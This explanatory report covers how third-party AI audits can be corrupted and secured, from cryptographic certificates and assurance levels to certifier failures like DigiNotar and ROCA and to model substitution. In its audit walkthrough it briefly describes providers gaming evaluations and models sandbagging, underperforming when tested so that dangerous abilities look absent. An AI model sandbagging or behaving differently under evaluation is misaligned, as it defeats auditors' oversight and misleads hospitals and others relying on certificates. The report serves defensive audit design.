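# Securing AI audits against compromise

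## What an AI audit certifies and where it can be corrupted

In an AI audit, an outside body examines an AI system, or the company that builds it, and publishes its conclusion. Most people who use the conclusion never see the evidence, because much of it is confidential and the rest takes expertise to read. Accountants and product-testing laboratories have long worked this way, but AI companies have mostly checked their own work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify the safety and security claims of companies that build "frontier" systems, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The auditors would have deep access to information that the companies keep from the public.

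In a hypothetical audit, a hospital wants to use an AI assistant that writes and runs software, and it asks the company selling the assistant for proof that it will not help an intruder attack computer systems. The company (the provider) hires a testing firm (the auditor). After three weeks of tests, the auditor issues a one-page certificate that version 4.2 of the assistant passed a named test of resistance to cyber misuse. The hospital and the insurer that sets its premium are relying parties, because they act on the certificate without seeing the test transcripts. In older industries, a separate certifier often issues the certificate after someone else does the testing, but in AI the auditor often does both.

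An AI audit certificate covers one version of one system, in one configuration, on the dates of the tests, against the tests that the auditor chose. It can therefore be accurate and still mislead readers who assume it covers more. Desai (2026), the head of Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, describes in *Schellman CEO* an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

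### The audit, step by step

The provider and auditor first have to agree on exactly what is under test. The assistant consists of a model file, standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, tools it can call, and rules that route some requests to other models. Brundage and colleagues point out that a modest change, such as a new tool or a looser filter, can materially alter the risk even if the model stays the same. A provider could submit a more cautious configuration than the one it sells, and the certificate would then describe a system that no customer uses. It could also submit its best-behaved product and not disclose an internal version with wider permissions.

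The auditor then chooses the tests. The provider may press for a narrow scope, or an insider may give the provider the questions in advance so that it can train the assistant on them. The assistant's high score then measures its preparation. An auditor who lacks the skill to write hard questions produces the same false result, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

Auditors usually test a model by sending it questions on the provider's own servers. The provider could recognise the auditor's account and apply stricter filters to it, or alter the answers before they reach the auditor. Some models may also underperform when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. Any of these could make a dangerous ability look absent.

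While the tests run, the auditor records the questions, answers, settings and scores as evidence. Anyone who can write to those records, whether a dishonest employee or an intruder in the auditor's network, could delete the failed runs. An honest reviewer who reasoned correctly would then reach the wrong verdict because the records were incomplete.

The verdict depends on the auditor's judgement, which pressure can sway. Desai imagines a provider that disputes a serious finding or pushes to narrow it. An auditor who fears losing the client may then call the finding minor and pass the assistant. A competitor might also bribe the auditor to fail it.

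An audit can be corrupted even when the certificate is published. A thief who steals the auditor's signing key can issue certificates for systems that nobody tested, without needing access to any model. A provider with a genuine certificate could also edit it, changing "version 4.2" to "version 5.0" or cutting the sentence on what the audit did not cover.

Someone then has to keep the certificate valid. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a conclusion that was accurate at the time of the assessment may mislead within days or weeks. The provider might ship version 4.3 and keep displaying the old certificate, or the auditor might find a mistake in its own work and stay silent. The hospital would then be relying on a statement that is no longer true. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding include the conditions under which it is valid and expire automatically when one of them fails.

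Careful work late in an audit cannot repair damage done earlier. If the provider swapped the system at the start, flawless testing, record-keeping and publication make the wrong result more convincing without correcting it.

### Hash, signature and commitment

Three cryptographic tools recur at almost every step. All of them fix a file in place so that nobody can change it unnoticed.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, computed by a public formula that turns any file, from a single word to a model of several hundred gigabytes, into a string of fixed length. Under the common formula SHA-256, "hello" gives 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives 64 that begin 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the auditor prints the model file's hash on the certificate, anyone with a copy of a model file can check whether it is the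 one the auditor tested. The hospital has no copy, because the provider runs the assistant on its own servers, so the hospital cannot use the hash alone to confirm that the assistant runs the tested model.

A digital signature shows who issued a document and that nobody has altered it since. The signer keeps one number secret and publishes others that match it. In a toy version of the RSA scheme, the auditor publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. Suppose the hash of the certificate is 4. The auditor raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, the hospital raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the hash. If the provider has edited the version number, the certificate has a different hash, say 9, and the check fails. A forger needs the secret 7, and can work it out here because 33 is easy to factor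 into 3 times 11. Real keys replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits that no one can factor with today's computers.

A commitment lets someone fix a secret now and reveal it later. Suppose the assistant passes the audit if it gives an attacker usable help in at most 5 of 100 attempts. The auditor wants to hide this limit from the provider until the tests are over, and the provider wants to be sure that the auditor does not change it afterwards. So the auditor writes "5" next to a long random number, hashes the two together and publishes the hash. After the tests, the auditor reveals both numbers, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the limit is the original one. Without the random number, the provider could hash every number from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. The auditor must also publish the commitment in one dated public place, because otherwise it could prepare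 several commitments with different limits and later reveal whichever suited it.

None of these tools makes a finding true. A bribed employee's signature verifies as well as an honest one's, and so does a thief's.

The cryptography behind a certificate's signature can also weaken. In early December 2026, three US cybersecurity bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, though the three saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic had just published a new method by which a future quantum computer could attack ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist such machines. The method would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The official warning concerns a different discovery,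 which has not been made public, a US official said in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. These reports give no reason to distrust signatures on certificates today, but they are a reason for a scheme to record which algorithm it used on each certificate and to be able to sign again with another.

### False pass, false fail and leak

A false pass is a certificate for a system that should have failed. The hospital installs the assistant, and the harm falls on people who had no part in choosing the auditor. Most of the corruption described above is meant to produce a false pass, since the provider usually pays for the audit and wants to pass.

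A false fail denies a certificate to a system that deserved one. The provider loses the sale, and the hospital may buy something worse. A competitor could have a motive to cause a false fail, and so could the auditor, if it can extract money by threatening to fail a sound product. Even a few proven false fails would give every provider with a bad result an excuse to dismiss it.

Either error can also happen by chance. If the pass mark is 5 in 100 and the attempts are independent, an assistant that helps attackers 3% of the time will still fail about 8% of audits, and one that helps them 8% of the time will pass about 18%. A wrong certificate is therefore only weak evidence of corruption, and an investigator needs other evidence.

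An audit can also cause harm by leaking information, even when its verdict is correct. The auditor may see model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), security documents and records of past incidents. Brundage and colleagues warn that such access exposes the provider to theft and sabotage, and that an auditor with several AI companies as clients may carry information from one to another. A leak can also harm others, because whoever steals the weights can run the model without its filters. If the auditor's private test questions leak, the next provider can train its model on them and pass an audit it should fail.

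Reducing one of these harms can increase another. A stricter pass mark lets fewer bad systems through but fails more good ones, unless the auditor runs more tests. Deeper access for the auditor makes it harder for the provider to hide things, but it also means that someone who breaks into the auditor's office can steal more.

### Four levels of assurance

How much an auditor can conclude depends on how far they have to trust the provider's word. Brundage and colleagues use this degree of trust to sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They give their cost estimates with "very high uncertainty".

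| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor can conclude | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Standard tests turned up no glaring problem in this system | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that take skill to draw out |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Partial view of the system's internals; logs; staff interviews | The company's own tests can be reproduced, and it followed its release rules in the cases examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
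| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full view of all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware supply |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Signed evidence from the hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | The company complies, even if it is trying hard to cheat | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

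The hospital's certificate belongs at AAL-1. It resembles the proposal's example for that level, in which three weeks of queries yield "no evidence" that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The strength of that negative result depends on how hard the auditor looked and whether the provider was honest.

The main divide in the scheme is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and carelessness but are much less likely to catch fraud. An AAL-2 auditor checks that the model under test matches the one in use, which defeats a crude swap, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. Auditors set out to detect deliberate deception only at AAL-3 and above. Even then, according to the proposal, a very sceptical reader would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

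Defences against a corrupt auditor also appear mainly at the higher assurance levels. A single organisation or small team can carry out an AAL-1 audit, and nothing in the audit will show whether they have been infiltrated or bribed. AAL-2 adds independence rules, such as waiting periods for staff who move between auditor and provider, which make collusion less likely but don't reveal it. At AAL-3, several auditors take part, at least one of whom must be honest and competent, and an oversight body can inspect the audit itself. AAL-4 adds teams with no shared dependencies.

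In January 2026 only AAL-1 was ready for use, and a few recent assessments had reached it. AAL-2 was forecast to be ready by the middle of the year. AAL-3 would possibly follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both only with heavy investment. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models, so they benefit from demand for audits. Their account of what the cheaper levels miss runs against that interest. It is also the most useful part of the scheme for a relying party, because a certificate with no stated level doesn't show whether the auditor looked for deceit at all.

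### Which audits are required or promised

As of early December 2026, few AI companies are legally required to let an outsider audit their safety work. The clearest requirement is in Illinois, whose governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July. California and New York already had safety laws for large AI developers, but Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits don't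 start until January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

An Illinois audit will check whether a company follows its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, which each company must publish (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). A company that fully follows an undemanding framework could pass, so relying parties will have to read the framework along with the audit.

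California has started by regulating the auditors. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, CIO Dive reported. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, and SB 813 establishes how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. As CIO Dive describes them, neither bill requires providers to undergo an audit. According to a summary by the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025), the minimum standards in an earlier version of AB 1405 applied to audits conducted under any state statute, so the duty to undergo an audit had to come from another law. That summary predates the signed version by more than a year.

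Congress could still override the Illinois duty. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, one of which is third-party audits. On November 19 one of its sponsors released an outline under which state laws more protective than the bill would survive, but no full text has followed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Earlier federal attempts to override state AI laws came through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute. The Illinois duty therefore stands for now, but a provider planning for 2028 cannot be sure it will last.

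For most of the uses that the European Union's AI Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, the provider assesses its own system. Outside bodies examine some biometric systems, and AI inside products such as medical devices that already need outside approval. An amending law in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. A voluntary code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to use independent external evaluators, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company searched and found nobody qualified.

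The nearest deadline comes from a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Under the accord, each company sets up internal controls and an internal team to check them, hires an independent external auditor or evaluator, and has a board committee oversee the rest. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026 and to aim for a first board committee review by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

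The companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing the accord and a year before the Illinois audit duty begins, but very little has been agreed about what the audits will contain. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and the companies are to work out standards among themselves. Desai adds that it leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm would gain from stricter rules, but nothing in the accord stops a company from having its controls assessed by the firm that designed them. The head of a technology trade group said at a Washington panel on December 1 that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take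 Lead on AI Regulation*.

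## How one compromised certifier harms everyone who relies on certificates

The companies that signed the White House accord can each hire a different auditor, and a hospital comparing their products will probably give all the resulting certificates the same weight. The hospital then depends on every auditor, including some it has never heard of. Certification schemes for websites and security chips have worked like this for decades, and their failures show how problems at one certifier can affect everyone who relies on the scheme. An intruder can use the certifier to issue certificates to anyone, a flaw it misses can end up in millions of products, and companies that would fail elsewhere can go to it because its checks are easier to pass.

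### DigiNotar's false certificates

When a browser opens a secure website, it checks a certificate stating that the site's encryption key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities sign these certificates, and every browser has a list of the authorities it accepts. Any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any website. In 2011 these lists included DigiNotar, a Dutch firm, so whoever controlled DigiNotar could impersonate Google even if Google had never dealt with the firm.

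*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the break-in at DigiNotar. Fox-IT, a security company that DigiNotar called in on August 30, 2011, wrote the report for the Dutch government. The intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on June 17, moved into the office network, and on July 1 reached the servers that issued certificates. Those servers had no direct connection to the internet, so he relayed traffic through machines he already controlled. He produced the first false certificate on July 10.

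DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a separate hardware device, and staff activated each key with a smartcard, so an intruder who controlled only the servers should not have been able to sign anything. But some servers automatically signed lists of revoked certificates, which required an active key, so staff had evidently left some keys active. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) lists other failings. One weak password gave access to every certificate server, none of the servers Prins examined had antivirus software, and the public web servers ran outdated programs. The company had these weaknesses even though an outside firm regularly audited it and its certificate servers stood in a room shielded against electronic eavesdropping.

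DigiNotar's daily check of issued certificates against its office records had stopped working. When staff restored it on July 19, they found false certificates at once. By July 27 they had revoked 332 of them and believed they had contained the intrusion. But they had missed a certificate that covered all of Google's sites, because the server that issued it had no record of its serial number. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities about the intrusion.

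In August someone used that certificate to intercept Iranians' connections to Google, probably exposing their email and passwords. Browsers checked with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid, but the server, following the normal standard, returned "good" for any serial number it did not recognise. Hoogstraaten and colleagues used these checks to count 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. They treat the count as a very rough guide to the number of people affected, since several users can share an address and some old browsers never sent the request.

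The attack became public on August 28, when a Gmail user posted a warning from his Chrome browser. Chrome had an additional check for Google's own certificates, but most other websites had no such protection. Investigators identified 531 false certificates, including ones for Facebook, Skype and the CIA. They could not rule out more, because DigiNotar kept its logs on the certificate servers, where the intruder had deleted or altered records.

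Because nobody could reliably separate DigiNotar's genuine certificates from false ones, the lawyers, notaries and ministries that had bought genuine ones had to replace them too. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on September 3, most browser makers did the same, and a court declared the company bankrupt on September 20. Even then, the Dutch tax administration kept some of its DigiNotar certificates in use, with extra security measures, and accepted the remaining risk.

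Stealing an AI auditor's signing key would do similar harm, because every honest provider the auditor had certified would have to prove its claims again.

### Why more certifiers mean more risk

The more certifiers a scheme accepts, the more likely it is that at least one is compromised. Suppose a scheme accepts 20 certifiers, and each has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 get through the year safely is 0.98^20, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of at least one compromise. To bring that combined risk down to 2%, every certifier would have to cut its own yearly risk to about 0.1%.

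The 2% is an assumption, and so is the independence of compromises at different auditors. If all 20 auditors stored their keys with the same supplier, compromises would be rarer but would hit many auditors at once. Intruders also choose their targets. The DigiNotar intruder left a phrase in one of his scripts that investigators had also found after a breach that March at Comodo, another certificate authority. An attacker who can try all 20 auditors needs to compromise only the one with the weakest defenses.

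The sum applies to forgery, where an attacker who controls any accepted auditor can certify any system. A merely careless auditor does less damage because it can wrongly pass only the systems submitted to it. That damage depends on which providers choose the auditor and how many products contain the systems it passed.

### One flaw in a billion chips

In 2017 a team of mostly Czech researchers found a weakness, now called ROCA, in security chips made by Infineon. The chips produced keys for RSA, the signature scheme described in the previous section. The two primes behind an RSA public number have to be unpredictable as well as large, so that nobody can split the number into them.

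Infineon's software built its primes to a formula, most likely to save time on a slow chip. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), worked out the formula by studying large numbers of keys, without access to the software. Every prime had the form

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is a known product of small primes, "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M, and only k and a vary from one key to the next.

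In a small example, M is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, or 210. An ordinary large prime can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but a prime built to the formula can leave only 12, because the remainders of the powers of 65537 repeat every 12 steps. The public number is the product of two such primes and also leaves one of those 12 remainders, so anyone can spot a suspect key without knowing its primes. With an M this small, ordinary keys would often match by luck, but with Infineon's much larger M the chance is negligible.

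The same pattern makes the primes easier to find, because an attacker has far fewer candidates to try. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long but has only 99 bits of randomness. Nemec and colleagues estimated that factoring a 2048-bit key, the length used on Estonian identity cards, would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing, and that factoring a 1024-bit key would cost $76.

Devices with the flawed software had been certified under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard, and under Common Criteria, an international scheme, at level EAL 5+. Infineon submitted the software for certification in compiled form, without the human-readable source code. Common Criteria gave credit for designs that were hard for attackers to obtain, which Nemec and colleagues say rewarded secrecy and delayed the discovery of flaws. One of those colleagues, Svenda (2025), describes in *Breaking the Estonian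 ID card revisited* a conflict for testing laboratories between analysing products rigorously and keeping the vendor as a customer, and says users don't know what was tested. Neither source alleges that anyone bribed or hacked an evaluator, but the flaw still passed a demanding certification process and reached every product that used the software.

Those products included passports, laptops, login tokens and identity cards. Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. In *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) later put the figure at a billion chips or more. The buyers had separate suppliers and often separate certificates, but these did not protect them from a fault in a part their products shared.

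Estonia was badly exposed because its citizens use their cards to sign documents and log in to nearly 5,000 public and private services. Nemec and colleagues found weak keys for about 55% of 130,152 randomly chosen citizens. Anyone who cracked a weak key could impersonate the cardholder online and sign documents in their name.

The researchers told Infineon in February 2017, but the official warning channels did not make Estonia aware of the problem. According to Postimees' *vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet*, Austria cancelled affected certificates in June and sent out a notice, but RIA read it and initially decided it did not concern Estonian cards. RIA understood the problem only when the researchers contacted it directly on August 30. It told the public six days later in *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017).

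On November 3 the police suspended the certificates on 760,000 cards. Global Voices reported that about 35,000 people who needed their cards for work, such as officials and doctors, had priority for the update. By the end of March 2018, cardholders had renewed 494,000 cards, 95% of those in electronic use, according to RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). The authority knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaw. IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president* reports that Spain also deactivated certificates on its identity cards, and that a Spanish news site estimated more than 17 million cards could be affected.

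### When weak providers choose lax certifiers

A certifier with low standards can routinely certify bad products because it attracts the applicants that a stricter one would refuse, which economists call adverse selection. This differs from the cases of DigiNotar and Infineon's evaluators, who did not set out to certify bad products.

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested for this effect among websites. TRUSTe was the best-known seller of privacy seals, which websites displayed to reassure visitors. It relied largely on what applicants said about themselves and charged them up to $7,999 a year. Edelman took about half a million of the most visited websites and looked up each one's results in automated tests by the company SiteAdvisor. Among other checks, SiteAdvisor gave each site's sign-up forms a fresh email address and counted the messages it received,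 and installed the programs that sites offered to scan for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

A seal helps visitors only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy ones. Of the 924 sites with a seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one, so a visitor would have done slightly better by avoiding the seal than by looking for it.

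Sites with sign-up forms and downloads may be more likely both to buy a seal and to fail an automated test, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with such features. The link between the seal and untrustworthiness became about a third weaker but remained statistically significant. The gap also narrows when less popular sites are included. Of all 1,554 TRUSTe members in January 2006, 3.4% were untrustworthy.

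TRUSTe disputed the study, arguing that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that at least two of the four sites Edelman had singled out were no longer in its program. Harsh testing alone would not explain the gap, since SiteAdvisor tested sites without seals in the same way. TRUSTe's point about privacy is stronger. Its rules did not restrict spyware or the volume of email, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman's results therefore show that the seal was a poor guide to what he thought visitors cared about, but they don't prove that TRUSTe misapplied its own standard. A narrowly scoped AI certificate can mislead people in the same way.

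TRUSTe's members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of its first 28 sites, in January 1998, was later classed as untrustworthy, but untrustworthy sites made up 2.2% of members a year later and 3.4% by 2006. Edelman had no old test results, so he assumed that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it. He suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which less trustworthy sites could then benefit from by buying the seal. TRUSTe did little to stop them. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and it did not require any site to make changes in response to the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards.

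A stricter competitor did not drive TRUSTe out. The BBBOnLine privacy seal required more detailed checks, and only 3 of its 287 sites in Edelman's sample were untrustworthy. The sample was too small to establish that its members were better than average, and Edelman's estimate was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates. It stopped accepting new applicants after he drafted the paper.

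### What a certificate is worth

This example applies the same reasoning to AI audits, using made-up numbers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems are unsafe, and honest auditors pass 5% of unsafe systems and 95% of safe ones. One lax auditor passes everything. The table shows how the results change depending on which providers go to the lax auditor.

| Who goes to the lax auditor | Unsafe systems certified | Safe systems certified | Certified systems that are unsafe |
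|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |
| A random tenth of all systems | 14.5 | 859.5 | 1.7% |
| All the unsafe systems and no others | 100 | 855 | 10.5% |

If every auditor is honest, a hospital that insists on a certificate cuts its chance of getting an unsafe system from 10%, the rate when it picks at random, to 0.6%. If a random tenth of systems go to the lax auditor, the risk with a certificate nearly triples but stays low.

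In the last row, the lax auditor still has 100 of the 1,000 clients, but they are now the providers of all 100 unsafe systems. The certificate is useless to the hospital, because a certified system has a 10.5% chance of being unsafe, slightly higher than if the hospital had ignored certificates. The risk is higher because the only systems without a certificate are the 45 safe ones that honest auditors failed by mistake. Real providers would not sort themselves this perfectly, because some don't know that their systems are unsafe. But a market share of 10% is a poor guide to how much damage a lax auditor can do.

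All of this assumes that the hospital treats every auditor alike. If the certificate names the auditor and the hospital knows which one is lax, it can ignore that auditor's certificates. In the last row, everything the other auditors certified would then be safe. The lax auditor can do this damage only while relying parties can't or don't try to tell it from the rest.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

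AI auditing has far fewer certifiers than the web. Nemec and colleagues counted 173 top-level authority certificates on the list used by one version of the Ubuntu operating system, while only a handful of organisations can test a leading AI model in depth. Having three auditors instead of 20 lowers the chance of at least one compromise in a year from 33% to 6%. But each auditor might handle a third of all systems, so a single compromise would put a third of the certificates in doubt. The other two auditors would each have to take on 50% more work, just when clients had good reason to want more careful audits.

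A forged audit certificate for a famous AI model would probably attract attention, because there are few leading providers. Buyers also have time to check. A hospital takes weeks to buy an AI system and can phone the auditor, whereas a browser accepts a false web certificate in seconds without anyone reading it. But thousands of smaller companies sell products built on the leading models, and few people would notice a false certificate for one of them. The DigiNotar breach, in which attackers issued false web certificates, is a better warning for that part of the market.

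The closest parallel is ROCA, the flaw in keys generated by Infineon's chips. Many AI products run on the same few models, so a dangerous weakness that one audit of a model misses can reach every product that runs on it. These products differ more than Infineon's chips did, because each company adds its own filters and tools, some of which may block the weakness. No quick test like the one for ROCA keys would therefore show which products are affected. If auditors all used the same test questions, they would also miss the same weaknesses, and a second certificate would add little to the first.

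Adverse selection could be weaker or stronger in AI auditing than it was among websites. A leading AI company has more to lose from hiring a disreputable auditor than an obscure website had, and its customers can more easily find out whom it hired. But Edelman needed data on 924 certified sites and half a million others to expose TRUSTe. If auditors issued 20 certificates a year for leading models, the assumptions in the table would produce one bad certificate about every nine years with honest auditors, and one every three years if a random tenth of systems went to the lax auditor. Distinguishing those rates by results alone could take decades, so a scheme would have to examine how its auditors work.

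AI systems also change much faster than chips. This limits some of the harm. If a provider replaces a version after two months, a false certificate for it does damage for only two months, provided that nobody carries the certificate over to the next version. But the fast pace also makes the clean-up harder. Estonia knew which cards contained the flawed chip and could still fix them. By the time anyone discovers that an AI auditor was compromised, the provider may have retired the version the auditor tested, and a new audit of the current version won't show whether people had been using an unsafe one.

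### What the older schemes needed to survive

Someone who runs a certification scheme could fairly reply that one bad certifier is a normal and tolerable problem, because schemes have survived all of this before. Browsers still rely on certificate authorities, and browser makers have since cut off much larger ones, including WoSign and Symantec. Estonians still sign documents with their identity cards.

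A scheme's survival is weak evidence that it works, however. TRUSTe kept selling seals for years even though, by Edelman's figures, sites with a seal were slightly less likely to be trustworthy than sites without one. He suggests that a worthless seal can stay profitable because some users learn slowly or never check.

The web and Estonia recovered because outsiders could see that something was wrong. Chrome detected a false Google certificate without needing information from DigiNotar. Nemec and colleagues could measure the problem in Estonia because the country has a public directory of citizens' keys. For three other countries, they had only a few documents and could not say how many were affected. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, has since made web certificates easier to check. Outsiders who want to check an AI certificate usually have neither the test records nor the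 certifier's access to the model.

Recovery also required someone with the power to cut off the bad certificates for everyone. Browser makers could remove DigiNotar through a software update, and the Estonian police could suspend 760,000 cards in one day. No software checks an AI product's audit certificate before a hospital uses the product. If an auditor is compromised, someone has to find every customer, insurer and regulator that relied on its certificates and persuade each one to act.

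People then needed to replace the certificates they had lost. DigiNotar's customers could go to another authority. Estonians could update their cards from home, which worked because the cards already contained cryptographic software besides Infineon's. RIA says the country would have suffered much more without that software. An AI system would need a new audit from one of the few auditors still trusted, and an audit at the second of the four assurance levels can take months.

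Estonia was also lucky, because the researchers appear to have found the flaw before any criminal did, and they told Infineon eight months before announcing it. In Iran, the interception had been going on for more than three weeks when one Gmail user asked about a strange warning.

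## Tying the certificate to the system in use

The Estonian authorities could tell from a card's public key whether it had the flawed software. A hospital that uses an AI assistant over the internet has no such test. The hospital sends a question to the provider's servers, and nothing in the reply shows which model wrote it. The provider could give the auditor version 4.2 and answer the hospital with a different model, a practice researchers call model substitution.

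A provider may change the certified system to save money, without thinking about the audit. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to cut costs that a customer would struggle to notice. The provider can switch to a smaller model when its servers are busy, store the weights less precisely (quantization), drop the earlier part of a long conversation, or reuse an old answer to a similar question. It can also do any of these for only some requests. Ordinary updates, such as a move from version 4.2 to 4.3, also make the system in use differ from the certified one, without any deceit.

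There are four main ways to check that the audited model is the one in use.

| Method | What it assumes | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hash of the weights | Whoever checks has the model file | Minutes of computing | What runs on servers the checker can't inspect |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof software is correct, and the provider serves exactly the version that the proof covers | About 40 to 95 times the computing needed to run the model | Filters and tools outside the proof |
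| Hardware attestation | The chip's secret keys are safe, and nobody has tampered with the machine | Suitable chips, and someone independent to guard them | Fraud by whoever has the machine |
| Statistical comparison | The provider can't tell test questions from real ones | Ordinary queries, repeated for as long as the certificate lasts | Small or rare changes |

### A signed hash

If a hospital runs the model on its own computers, a hash of the model file on the signed certificate is enough to tie the certificate to that model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a similar fingerprint, which anyone can recompute if the model's weights are public.

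A hash stops the provider from later claiming that it submitted a different file, and it fixes the model that the other methods compare against, but it can't show what the provider runs on its own servers. Hashing should also cover more than the weights. The auditor can sign a list of hashes for the weights, system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), tool settings and filters.

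### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, use the example of an insurance company whose model approves or denies claims. An auditor wants to check that the model is accurate, but the company doesn't want to show it to anyone. They proceed as follows:

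1. The company publishes a commitment to its model, which fixes the model without revealing it.
2. The auditor tests the model, and the company proves that the results came from the committed model. If the model passes, the auditor can sign the commitment.
3. A customer later submits a claim. The company returns its decision with a proof that a private model computed the decision from this claim, and that this model is the one behind the signed commitment.
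4. The customer checks the proof. If the company used another model, the check fails.

A toy version shows how the customer can check a calculation without seeing the numbers in it. Suppose the company's model is a single formula that multiplies the customer's past claims by 3, multiplies their years with the company by 2, and adds the results. The 3 and the 2 are secret. To commit to them, the company picks two random numbers, 5 and 4, and publishes the remainders after dividing by 23:

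2³ × 3⁵ leaves 12

2² × 3⁴ leaves 2

A customer with one past claim and three years with the company should get a score of 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9. The company sends the score, along with the same combination of its random numbers, 5 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 17. The customer then does two calculations, again keeping only the remainders:

12¹ × 2³ leaves 4

2⁹ × 3¹⁷ leaves 4

The first uses the published numbers and the customer's own details, and the second uses what the company sent. The two match because raising a published number to a power multiplies the secret inside it, and multiplying two published numbers adds their secrets. The customer has therefore run the company's formula without learning the formula.

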